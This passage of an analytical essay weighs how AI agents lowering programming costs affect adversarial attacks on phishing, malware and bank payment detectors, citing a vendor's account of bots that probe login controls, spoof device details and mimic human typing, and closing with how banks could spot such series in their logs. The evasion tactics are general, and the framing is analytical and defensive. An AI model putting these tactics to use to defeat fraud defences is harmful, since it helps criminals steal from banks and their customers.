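Berlin's argument is weakest where he attributes the cost of an attack to engineering, because language models can now do much of the programming needed to build and test attack tools. The phisher who needed 40 pages to recover the £2,000 cost of a gradient attack would need only two if an AI agent reduced the cost to £100.

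An attacker still might not bother with a gradient attack, because the same agent could produce hundreds of pages with differently blurred or cropped logos. If enough of them get through, a gradient attack would earn him little more. Cheaper labour makes gradient attacks attractive once operators have learned to block the simple ones. It also helps operators, who can use AI to search for new alterations and retrain their detectors sooner.

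Labour is only part of the cost of an attack. If each of the roughly 2,880 failed payments in Lunghi and colleagues' attack on a random forest had used up a stolen card worth £10, the attack would have wasted about £28,800, however cheaply the program was written. The attack on an Italian bank's customers needed months of payment history, which an AI agent cannot invent. Criminals can make and test web pages, emails and malware much more freely, so cheaper labour should affect attacks on phishing, spam and malware detectors before it affects attacks on payment models.

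Banks are already seeing the change, according to Andries Maritz of the authentication vendor Entersekt. In Bizcommunity's *How AI in fraud is turning banks' own defenses against them*, he describes bots that probe a bank's login and payment controls, observe whether a login succeeds or a payment gets flagged, and use the results to find the weakest defences. He says they also vary their timing and the details that identify a device, and imitate irregular typing and mouse movements. If he is right, criminals are getting far more feedback than the operators of invisible systems intend to give them, and are using it for feature extraction.

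Maritz does not name any banks or say how many attacks there were, and his company sells protection against them. He says the bots get past "rule-based detectors", which may contain no machine learning. The article cites in support a Deloitte forecast that generative AI could bring American fraud losses to $40 billion by 2027, but that figure does not distinguish between fraud that deceives customers and fraud that deceives models. Maritz sees no new kinds of fraud, but he sees existing kinds of attack becoming more adaptable and efficient, which is the first effect that falling labour costs would have.

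An ordinary program can produce many variants, as one did when someone flooded VirusTotal with ransomware variants in 2020, so variety alone would not prove that AI was responsible. Better evidence would be a series of working pages or payments from one source in which each change followed the detector's last verdict, together with some trace of the agent that made them. A bank could look for such a series in its own logs by grouping refused and accepted attempts by device, recipient and time. It could then check whether the attempts moved steadily towards acceptance, and faster than a person could manage.
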